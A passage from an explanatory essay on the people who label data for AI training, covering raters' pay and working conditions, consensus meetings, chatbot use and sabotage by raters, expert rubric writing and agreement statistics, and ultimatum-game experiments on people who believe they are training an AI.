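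Lack of knowledge should have a similar effect. One super rater told The Guardian that he got several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle. He had to check the accuracy of answers to one on astrophysics and one on mathematics. Jackson-Artis had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. Raters could once skip such prompts. In December 2024, according to a TechCrunch report that The Guardian cites, Google told contractors working on Gemini to stop skipping them, rate the parts they understood, and note that they lacked the expertise.

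When raters can skip hard prompts, the dataset has fewer labels on those subjects unless someone better qualified takes the prompts. When they can't skip, the labels reflect only what a layperson can judge. The note would let Google give those labels less weight, but only if it stays attached to them and someone uses it.

Raters also said that the guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to apply them consistently. Sawyer noticed that answers she would have had to reject in 2024 had become acceptable in 2025. Under a document that GlobalLogic distributed in April 2025, the model could repeat a slur the user had typed but could not introduce one. Google told The Guardian that its policies on hate speech had not changed. If a developer pools labels from before and after such a document, the same answer can be labeled both a violation and acceptable. This would look like disagreement between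 raters, even though each had followed the guidelines in force at the time.

The ten raters who agreed to talk to a reporter are not a representative sample of the workforce, which the workers said numbered about 1,500 by then. All ten said they had become disillusioned with the job, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. But other evidence supports some of what they said. Bansal saw a copy of the April document, and in 2023 a rater at Appen, another Google contractor, had already written to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Google's chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous".

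Google told The Guardian that the ratings help to measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Google has reason to play down the role of people it doesn't employ, though the statement may well be accurate. If so, hurried ratings would distort Google's evaluation of Gemini rather than Gemini's training. They could still affect which version the public gets, because a company that compares two versions by their ratings will tend to release the one whose answers look better to hurried raters.

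The raters could not say which account was right. One said they had no idea where their work was going or what Google did with it. Raters can't easily steer a model when they don't know whether their ratings will be used to train a model, test one or do neither.

### Bringing raters into agreement

After a GlobalLogic rater submitted her ratings, other raters judged the same cases. If the ratings differed, the raters met to reach a consensus. One worker told The Guardian that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli, whom the article quotes as an expert on this kind of work, said that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation tend to sway such groups.

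Meetings between raters can also improve labels. If only one rater has looked up the drug dose, that rater's answer should win. On a question of taste, the result depends on who gives way. If 70% of careful raters prefer answer A in a pair, two of them will disagree 42% of the time. When each is equally likely to give way, A still gets 70% of the final labels, but the two raters' labels now always match. A developer who counts them as two independent opinions will overestimate the evidence by a factor of two.

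The damage is greater when one side wins more often. Suppose 45% of careful raters prefer a flattering answer to a plainer one, as in the earlier example, and those who prefer it win three quarters of the arguments. The share of final labels that favour flattery is then

$$0.45^2 + 2(0.45)(0.55)(0.75) = 57\%$$

and the order reverses. Winning just over 60% of the arguments would have been enough. Whether flattery's supporters are more forceful in meetings is anyone's guess, and the same arithmetic would apply to raters who like long answers or who know the guidelines by heart.

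An audit of the final labels would not find the problem, because the labels would all match. To measure it, a company would have to keep each rater's first answer and compare it with the answer after the meeting. GlobalLogic may have such records. The Guardian's article does not report how often raters disagreed or changed their minds, and its account of bullying comes from one anonymous employee.

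### Unclear standards and the fear of suspension

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers more people and companies. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers from 28 companies between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The union announced the results that September (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025).

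TechEquity and AWU-CWA recruited respondents for their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* through social media and workers' networks, and the survey's introduction mentions the aim of supporting organizations that "build worker power". People with complaints therefore had more reason to answer. The respondents also did many different jobs, including content moderation and rating search results, so the percentages describe a broad group of data workers rather than preference raters specifically. A few of the published figures are inconsistent. For example, the text gives the share of workers who had ever been suspended as "nearly a quarter (31%)".

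The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for waiting. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP news agency report, reports that Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier advertised higher rates for specialists, at $30 to $50 an hour. Scale AI told AFP that it makes its pay bands clear.

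Several workers described rules that gave them a reason to hurry despite hourly pay. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the estimate was often too short for accurate work. A worker at Telus, another supplier, said the company paid only for the estimated time. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, a task estimated at five minutes would pay $1.17, so someone who spent ten minutes on it would earn $7 an hour. A former Outlier worker described tasks that expired after an hour and then paid nothing. A rater on Google projects said another manager had told raters, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job".

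More than 60% of raters skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the estimated time was too short, and a third did so every week. If they skip the tasks with long answers, the raters who do label those answers will be unusually fast, patient or short of work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity didn't look at the labels, so they can't show which of these is true.

Only 14% of respondents found it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. Vague standards can improve people's work, as they did for Ho and colleagues' proofreaders, who did better with a vague target than with a clear one. But while extra effort helps a proofreader find more mistakes regardless of what the employer thinks, a preference rater may spend it working out what the reviewer wants.

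A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said a reviewer without that expertise had marked down the worker's answer. Managers discouraged the appeal and advised doing more tasks to raise the average score. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas reported having to reach 97% accuracy with guidelines that didn't cover many of the answers. If accuracy means matching another person's judgement, honest raters could reach 97% only on questions where almost everyone agrees. On closer comparisons, they would have to predict the other person's judgement, and their labels would agree far more than people's real preferences do.

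Fear of losing the work should make raters more careful only if they think careful work protects them, and several did not. One, who has a PhD, said the company let people go at random, however well they did the job. A former Outlier worker lost three months of work to a suspension and concluded, after a manager reversed it, that an automated flag had been the only reason. Of the respondents who had been suspended, 88% were not paid while suspended. Workers who believe that suspensions are arbitrary won't expect closer reading to protect them. They still have reason to avoid anything that might look odd, such as an unusual opinion or a task that takes too long.

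The workers' view may be wrong, since companies rarely explain suspensions and people seldom think their own dismissal was fair. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) describes indirect signs that the people who commission data work use to identify good data and filter out "bad" workers. A worker who doesn't know these signs could easily mistake a consistent rule for a random one.

GlobalLogic laid off many of its raters, but the cause is disputed. WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* reported that more than 200 contractors were laid off in at least two rounds, while AFP (2025) reported almost 250 dismissals after several workers had complained about pay. GlobalLogic employees had published a letter calling for fairer pay and more job security that April, according to The Nation (2025). The sequence makes retaliation plausible but doesn't prove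 it. Even if the layoffs weren't retaliation, they may have affected the labels if the remaining raters believed they were, because those raters would then have had reason to keep quiet about a bad guideline as well as about their pay.

### Letting a chatbot do the rating

A contractor short of time can also ask a chatbot which answer is better. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people, according to one internal document. Two of them said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One reported seeing it "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. This contractor had "needed a little boost", did not enjoy the job and had no sense of contributing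 to society. Pay was therefore the only remaining reason to make an effort, since the contractor lacked the interest and sense of meaning that Krosnick and Alwin listed.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train models. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. Its clients pay for human judgement, so it has an interest in appearing strict. Neither Mercor nor the contractors said how many people had been removed.

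Senior contractors check whether evaluators are using chatbots to do their work. A leaked document forbids them to use AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable, and tells them not to reveal what made them suspicious, because that would make it easier for evaluators to hide their chatbot use. The signs they look for include repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work. Apart from speed, these signs appear in the written critique, so a contractor who asks a chatbot for a verdict and then explains it in her own words would leave few of them.

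Researchers have tried to measure AI use among crowdworkers. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early estimate by asking workers on Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy on two marketplaces. The largest and newest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), matched people's donated ChatGPT histories with the times they were working on Prolific.

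| Study | People and work | Evidence of AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers summarizing abstracts | Keystrokes and a text classifier | 33–46% of workers |
| Xu and Malkin | 250 people answering a survey in 2025 | Copying, pasting and other signs in at least one written answer | Over 80% on Mechanical Turk, under 10% on Prolific |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 408 weekly ChatGPT users, 712,930 Prolific submissions, 2022–2026 | ChatGPT output that answered or helped to answer a question | 1% of submissions, though 68% of workers had done it at least once |

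The results probably differ more than the behaviour does. Veselovsky and colleagues studied summarizing, which chatbots do well, and were unsure whether their estimate would hold for other work. Xu and Malkin could not confirm that a suspicious answer came from a chatbot. Both studies also counted people on a single task, while Sehgal and colleagues counted submissions across more than 127,000 studies. Someone who used ChatGPT once in a thousand submissions counts as a user in one column of their results but hardly affects the share of submissions in the other.

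The 21 heaviest users, the top 5%, made 64% of the assisted submissions. The published figures imply that even they used ChatGPT in only about 5 or 6% of their submissions. Sehgal and colleagues found no increase over more than three years.

Workers seem reluctant to admit using AI on studies. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers by Sehgal and colleagues, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever done so. Others answered through a *list experiment*, in which each person reports only how many statements on a list are true, which keeps individual answers hidden. This gave an estimate of 14%, not clearly different. Yet 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT every week, and if these weekly users behaved like the workers who donated their histories, about 43% of the whole sample should have said yes. Shame or fear may explain part of the gap, but people may also forget a single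 instance or not think of a quick question as "help". Measurement errors could also contribute. The donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so wrongly classifying one submission as assisted could cause a worker who had never used AI to be counted as having used it.

About 53% of assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, and 55% involved something personal or subjective, such as a preference or an evaluation. So people ask ChatGPT for opinions and for answers they could give with one click. Prolific's detector screens only open-ended questions. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came with instructions that clearly prohibited AI.

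Contractors at Mercor face a much harsher penalty, which should discourage them. But Sehgal and colleagues also found that assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks and among heavier ChatGPT users, and rating projects for OpenAI may well combine all three. So the 1% could be too high or too low for contractors. It also covers only ChatGPT, though three quarters of the donors used another chatbot more than once a month.

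If many raters consult the same chatbot, their labels will reflect its preferences. Those labels would agree with each other and probably pass golden questions, so these raters would score well on the usual checks. The effect depends on how many raters do this. In the flattery example, just over 9% of raters were enough to reverse the order. If 1% of labels came from a chatbot that always chose the flattering answer, that answer's share would rise only from 45% to 45.6%. Developers also buy labels from models on purpose, so a chatbot's opinion has some value. The harm is that the developer has paid for human judgments and counts these labels as such, when they may only pass one model's preferences on to the next.

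### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox they had chosen answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor had felt guilty about doing such work at all, and doubted that the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of others were also rating answers.

Sabotage is steering by someone who wants the model to be worse. A saboteur who reads both answers and reverses her honest choice does about twice as much damage as a rater who clicks at random, because she cancels a careful colleague's vote as well as contributing nothing herself. If a share $s$ of raters do this, the majority's lead over 50% is multiplied by $1 - 2s$, compared with $1 - s$ for random clicking, so 15% of raters sabotaging would do as much harm as 30% clicking at random.

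A saboteur who always picks the worse answer would fail nearly all golden questions, which have known correct answers, unless she recognized them and answered them honestly. Repeating questions would not expose her, because her choices would be consistent. A contractor who alternates between sabotage and random clicking should fail both kinds of check often enough for a company that runs them to notice. 404 Media doesn't report whether any company did.

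One rater anonymously claims to have done this, but a single account doesn't show how many others do. The contractor's doubt about the effect is reasonable for a large project. One saboteur among 200 equally productive raters shrinks each majority's lead by 1%, but in a team of ten specialists, the same person would shrink it by 20%.

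## Professionals paid to grade answers in their own field

On a team of ten specialists, each person's judgement has far more influence than it would among hundreds of general raters. Since 2025, AI developers have hired many more specialists, including lawyers, doctors, scientists and screenwriters, to write model answers and the criteria for scoring them. Mercor alone was paying contractors over $1.5 million a day in November 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Lora Kelley's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026).

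For an article in The Verge and New York Magazine, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work. The article also ran in Chinese on 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). According to Dzieza, models improved quickly at programming because a computer can check whether code runs. No computer can check in the same way whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so developers pay professionals to write down what a good one contains.

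### From a choice to a scoring rubric

The professionals' list of criteria is called a *rubric*. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader marks it as met or not met, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

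where $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion *i*, and $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long she has to challenge an eviction. A lawyer writing the rubric gives 8 points for the correct deadline, 5 for explaining how to file, and 2 for advising her to see a lawyer. Answer A has the deadline and the filing instructions, so it scores 13/15, or 0.87. Answer B has the deadline and the advice to see a lawyer, so it scores 10/15, or 0.67. If the lawyer had given that advice 7 points instead of 2, B would rank above A, with 0.75 to 0.65, even though nobody disagrees about what either answer contains.

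A rater choosing between two answers gives one overall verdict, while a rubric writer decides what matters in an answer and how much. The writer may also grade answers against the rubric, but a language model often does this instead. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 legal and financial professionals write 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks, then used OpenAI's o4-mini to apply them to answers from 20 models. A motive that affects a rubric therefore affects every answer scored with it, rather than the single label produced by a choice between two answers.

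*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) asked holders of PhDs, MBAs and similar qualifications to write a difficult question and a rubric of 15 to 60 criteria, give a reason for each criterion, and grade three models' answers. Each task took 10 to 20 hours. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement, so the experts also had to satisfy a reviewer.

### What the work pays

*The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job site AITraining.jobs, compares the hourly rates that platforms advertise. The table shows its highest and lowest platform medians for 7 November to 4 December 2026.

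| Field | Highest | Lowest | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Platforms hire in different countries, which explains some of the gap. But even among jobs in law, medicine and finance that are open to US residents, the highest median was 12.5 times the lowest. Writers tend to earn less than the top rates in the table. A journalist who spoke to Nieman Lab made about $35 an hour at Outlier. Katya, a former content marketer whom Dzieza interviewed, was drawn in by an advertisement for copywriting from $45.

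Advertised rates are a poor guide to income because the work is irregular. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors $4 million a day, which averages about $133 each, or three hours of work at $45 an hour. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer describes a project that was supposed to provide 20 hours of work a week for two months. It ended without notice one morning, after the writer had worked about 20 hours in total.

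Data companies can pay by the hour or by the task. Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, a guide for AI developers, recommends hourly pay and explains how each arrangement can go wrong.

| Payment rule | What it rewards | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee per task | Finishing quickly | Raters rush the instructions and pick easy tasks. The data company hires cheap labour and reviews little. |
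| Hourly rate | Taking as long as a hard task needs | Raters work slowly. The data company recommends people who are more qualified, and more expensive, than the job requires. |
| Hourly rate with a time limit per task | Staying within the limit | Raters avoid complex tasks. |

Mercor has an interest in the answer. It takes a fixed percentage of what contractors earn, so it makes more when rates or hours go up. To its credit, the guide does list the temptation to recommend over-qualified people. It gives no data to show that hourly pay produces better labels, or that experts are less likely to be dishonest for a little extra money. (Contractors on Mercor's own projects have admitted using chatbots.)

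Dzieza also interviewed a worker who under-reported his hours. Mercor tracks working time with software called Insightful. Chris, a former television writer, switched it off while reading instructions so that he would look faster, and when he ran over the limit he switched it off again and finished the task unpaid. Managers had been threatening to remove slow workers. A retail specialist saw the limit for each task fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. At $45 an hour, someone who still needs eight hours but records only three and a half earns less than $20 for each hour worked, much like the Telus worker who was paid only for the estimated time. Under-reporting also makes the limit look reasonable in the company's records, which may encourage managers to lower it again.

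### What experts want from the work

Many take the work because they need the money. Katya had lost her marketing work to AI and signed Mercor's contract as soon as it arrived. Her project was paused two days after she started and soon cancelled. A later project paid $8 an hour less for harder tasks. Chris has no other income. Needing the money gives them the same reason to please a reviewer as the contractors who rate ChatGPT and Gemini, but a rubric writer can do so in ways that are harder to see.

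Developers sometimes want only questions that their models get wrong. The person who writes the question also writes the rubric, so she can make the model fail by asking something harder or by demanding more from the answer. A reviewer would have more trouble rejecting a criterion that merely sounds exacting than one that is silly. Experts on such projects could therefore write stricter rubrics than they would apply to a junior colleague. A developer could check this by asking experts who are not paid to make the model fail to write rubrics for the same questions.

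Concern for professional reputation probably has little effect on how these experts label. A lawyer's reputation depends on work that clients and colleagues can see, but one Mercor agreement lets contractors say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab. Since only the reviewer sees her labels, a lawyer has little reason to shape them to impress other lawyers. She might still shape them to fit her idea of herself as a good lawyer, which is closer to Paulhus's self-deception than to impression management.

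No one ever told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for. Managers called the developer "the client", and contracts forbid workers who learn its name from telling even their colleagues. This secrecy makes it hard to write a good rubric, even for someone who doesn't want to steer the model. In the eviction example, advice to see a lawyer deserves more weight if the chatbot will serve tenants than if it will serve law firms. A lawyer who doesn't know who the users will be has to guess, and will probably fall back on what she would tell her own clients.

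Professionals who grade answers in their own field may be cautious out of habit. Lawyers, doctors and financial advisers get used to warning people about risks, partly because clients can sue them if they don't. PRBench has separate categories of criteria for disclosing legal, ethical and regulatory risks. The rubric alone can't show whether these criteria simply describe good advice or also reflect a habit of self-protection, carried into a setting where the expert is unlikely to be sued.

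Some people also enjoy the work. Katya liked her first project, which felt to her like a real job. Mercor's guide advises developers to keep raters excited and fulfilled because people who find their work meaningful use their time better. This is plausible, but the guide gives no evidence for it.

Pride in a craft can also make the work painful. Katie Williams, a video editor who rated clips for Mercor, told the Wall Street Journal, "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday", as Futurism reported. A screenwriter told Dzieza that an Emmy-winning documentary director had compared the work to being handed a shovel to dig one's own grave. An expert who feels this way might leave the most valuable techniques out of a rubric, and a reviewer would have trouble noticing the omission. But Chris, who is certain that ChatGPT replaced him on his television show, worked unpaid hours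 to keep his place, and his need seems to have outweighed his resentment.

Experts who fear replacement might mark AI work down when they compare it with work by a human in their own occupation. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) ran such comparisons for 44 occupations in *GDPval*, an OpenAI study. The graders saw unlabelled work and spent over an hour on each comparison. In 47.6% of comparisons, they rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the human's, so any prejudice was not overwhelming. It could still have lowered the figure, because graders may have recognized the AI's work by its style. Grok, for instance, occasionally referred to itself by name. Randomly labelling the same piece of work "human" or "AI" would measure the prejudice directly.

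### How often experts agree

Experts in these studies agreed almost perfectly on some tasks and hardly at all on others. To compare them, it helps to allow for agreement by luck. *Kappa* does this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two people agree and $p_c$ is how often they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

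Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. But physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so two physicians guessing at that rate would agree 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of the time. Correcting the observed 77.5% agreement for chance gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

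Studies of emotional support and therapy have found some of the lowest agreement. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers on eight qualities. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), panels of eight to ten counselling experts scored simulated therapy sessions in Japanese. Both studies used the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the answers. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored how far answers soothed users, helped them see a problem differently, or endorsed their view of it.

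| Study | What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether an answer met a criterion (science, finance, consulting) | κ = 0.91 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Whether an answer met a criterion (law, finance) | κ = 0.59 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether an answer met a criterion (medicine) | 77.5%, or κ ≈ 0.36 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work was better (44 occupations) | 70.8% |
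| *What Users Cannot See* | Soothing, reframing and endorsing | κ = 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight qualities of mental health answers, each from 1 to 5 | ICC = 0.09–0.30 |
| *Distinct Profiles* | Quality of simulated counselling | ICC = 0.03–0.26 |

The measures differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. The large gaps probably have more to do with the questions than with the professions. One ProfBench criterion is that the answer "states that a breach of IFFIm's liquidity policy could negatively impact" the rating of IFFIm, a fund that pays for vaccines. Two finance graduates can check whether that statement is there, whereas Jafari's psychiatrists had to decide how empathetic an answer was.

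A kappa of 0.91 therefore shows that experts can apply a precise rubric consistently, but not that they would have written the same one. Akyürek and colleagues, who work for Scale AI, a seller of expert data, came closer to testing this by asking an independent expert whether each criterion was valid. The answer was yes 93.9% of the time. But a lawyer can accept a colleague's criterion as valid even if she wouldn't have thought of it herself or given it 7 points. A more revealing test would be to have two lawyers separately write rubrics for the same question and see whether both rubrics rank the answers the same way.

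GDPval let the experts decide what mattered, and they agreed less. Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time. Ignoring ties, that is about the rate we would expect if 82% of the profession preferred one piece of work in each pair and 18% preferred the other.

### Carelessness or a different school of practice

Experts can disagree because one of them wasn't paying attention, because the question left something out, or because they hold different views of good practice. Collecting more labels averages out only the random lapses of attention.

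Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians in HealthBench disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% when the only uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Carelessness alone would not explain this pattern unless physicians were more careless on the incomplete prompts. A developer could reduce some of the disagreement by supplying the missing details, although these categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

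Few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Differences between physicians in how often they marked criteria as met accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the labels. A simple personal motive, such as wanting to look rigorous on every case, is therefore unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. This result doesn't rule out a motive that most physicians share, because a shared motive would increase agreement. It also doesn't rule out lapses of attention, because no physician judged the same case twice.

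Jafari and colleagues found much larger differences between individuals. All three psychiatrists had practised using the scales in a 90-minute session. When rating whether an answer made the chatbot's limits clear, psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5. C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that psychiatrist A gave a 4.

Krosnick and Alwin would expect someone saving effort to give nearly everything the same score. But C explained in an interview afterwards that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few did. C thought the reminder essential because a chatbot can't determine how isolated a user is or who else the user could turn to. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy. C's explanation fits the scores, and Jafari and colleagues have released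 the ratings, so anyone can check it further by looking at the 28 answers that C scored differently from the rest. If C was applying this standard, the higher-scoring ones should contain the reminder.

The three psychiatrists also had different overall priorities. A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, B whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and C whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. They disagreed more about answers on suicide than on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 points. A developer who hired only C would train a chatbot to remind users constantly that it is an AI, while one who hired only A would not. If one psychiatrist gives an answer a 4 and another gives it a 2, the average of 3 matches neither one's standard.

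C explained the demand for a disclaimer by the user's circumstances and didn't mention lawsuits, though the demand looks like a liability habit. Jafari and colleagues add that the psychiatrists' ratings partly reflected their existing views on whether AI should provide mental health support at all. Of the findings in these studies, this one comes closest to linking what an expert wants with the labels she gives. The evidence is three interviews held after the psychiatrists finished rating, when people can easily justify what they have already done.

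None of the studies recorded how badly the experts needed the money or whether they feared being replaced, so none can connect those motives to the labels. An experiment could test the effect of fearing replacement by splitting lawyers at random into two groups, then telling one group that their rubrics will train a tool to assist lawyers and the other that their rubrics will train a tool to replace lawyers. If both groups wrote rubrics for the same questions, any difference beyond chance in their criteria and weights would come from what they had been told.

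## Players who believed they were training an AI

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), Treiman, Ho and Kool of Washington University in St. Louis had people play a bargaining game. They told some players that their choices would train an AI and did not mention training to the rest. Players who expected to train an AI rejected more unfair offers, although each rejection cost them money.

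### The ultimatum game

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. In experiments, responders often reject offers of less than 30% of the total, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

The players came from Prolific, and all of them played as responders. Each answered 24 proposals for dividing $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and Treiman and colleagues counted $1 to $3 as unfair.

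The real stakes were much smaller, because the experimenters paid each player only 5% of their earnings from one round, picked at random at the end, plus a base rate of $8.50 an hour for a six-minute session. Accepting a $3 offer was therefore worth 15 cents at most. If each amount came up equally often, a player could expect a bonus of 17.5 cents by accepting every offer, or 12.5 cents by rejecting all the unfair ones.

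Players in the training group were told that in a later session they would meet the AI they had trained, and that the bonus would then rise to 15%. In every round they saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI would learn from their response, but nobody told them how it would learn. The control group also heard about the later session, but heard nothing about training and did not see the picture.

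A second experiment added a group who trained an AI that only other participants would encounter. Treiman and colleagues chart the acceptance rates without listing them, so the table gives standardized differences calculated from their test statistics. A value of 0.5 means the group named first rejected more offers than the other by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual players differ.

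| Comparison | Players | Unfair offers | Fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: training an AI they would meet, against control | 110 and 103 | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| Experiment 2: training an AI they would meet, against control | 127 and 101 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Experiment 2: training an AI for others, against control | 107 and 101 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Experiment 2: an AI they would meet, against an AI for others | 127 and 107 | −0.05 | 0.18 |

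All three comparisons with the control group show a clear effect on how often players rejected unfair offers. If rejection rates followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations would mean that about 73% of the people training an AI rejected unfair offers more often than the average control player. The same condition produced a difference of only 0.36 in the first experiment, though chance could easily explain the gap between the two results. The effect on fair offers appeared only in the second experiment and seems to have come from the $4 offers, the least generous of the fair ones.

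Players accepted offers from the AI about as often as offers from people, so they were not simply punishing a machine.

### Why they turned money down

Self-interest could explain the results of the first experiment. Rejecting low offers might teach the AI to make better ones in the later session, which paid three times as much. If the AI raised its average offer from $3.50 to $5 and again made half of the offers, a player would gain about 11 cents later for the 5 cents she gave up now.

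In the second experiment, some players expected their AI to face only other people, which removed that incentive. They rejected unfair offers about as often as the players who expected to face their own AI, so the effect doesn't require personal gain. Personal gain could still increase the effect, because groups of this size can't rule out a contribution of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

Treiman and colleagues suggest reciprocity as a subtler form of self-interest. A player might train a fair AI for strangers in the hope that strangers are doing the same for her. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a further version of the experiment in which players learned that no one in the study would encounter the AI. The results were very similar, which suggests that reciprocity explains little of the players' behavior.

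The best evidence against calculation comes from an experiment that reversed the AI's role. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told players that the AI would learn to *respond* to proposals, which would later come from either the players themselves or other participants. A player who expected to bargain with this AI would earn the most by accepting every low offer, since she would keep the money now and teach the AI to accept her own low offers later. Players rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people mostly rely on intuition when they train an AI. But someone who had deliberated and decided that an AI should reject unfair offers would also have rejected them, so the result is stronger evidence against greed than against deliberation.

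The remaining explanation is the one in the title of the 2023 paper, that people want to make AI fair. The experimental designs are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the experimenters never asked players for their reasons. In a WashU news release, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that the experiment may only have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers: "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences". On this account, mentioning AI training makes people think about how one ought to behave, and they would behave the same way even if the AI learned nothing from them.

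Players may also have wanted to look fair to the experimenters. The 2023 design can't rule this out, because only the training group saw a picture of a webcam in every round, which may have made them feel watched. Showing the picture to both groups, with a caption about training for one and about routine recording for the other, would separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of believing they were training an AI.

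In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), some players could decide whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read how the AI would use their data. Most agreed to contribute, and most skipped the explanation. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like players who knew nothing about training, while those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. This is some evidence that a vague sense of being observed is not enough to make people stricter. But the readers chose to read, and people who read such notices may be stricter about fairness to begin with. In a second experiment, players spent about as long on a detailed explanation as on a brief one, and their behaviour changed similarly.

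The last possible explanation for the players' behaviour is habit. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU. After the first session, they invited players back to play the same game and told them that this time their choices would not train an AI. People who had trained an AI before still rejected more unfair offers than people who had not. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become habitual.

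Habit may explain why the difference between the groups lasted, but it can't explain why the difference arose, since players were randomly assigned to train an AI or not and had not yet formed a routine. The difference could also have lasted because players wanted to be consistent, or because they had decided in the first session that $3 out of $10 is not acceptable. Which explanation is right may matter little for a rating project. A developer who moves raters from a training project to a test, and tells them so, could still get the labels they would give if they thought they were training a model.

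### Choices that train an algorithm for someone else

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports what looks like the opposite result. The experiment used the *dictator game*, in which one player decides on a split and the other has to take it. The 161 dictators, all students, each made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner. A real algorithm then learned from those choices and made a 31st on the dictator's behalf. The experimenters paid out the algorithm's choice and one of the dictator's own, picked at random. Participants earned about €13 on average, so a generous choice could cost euros rather than cents.

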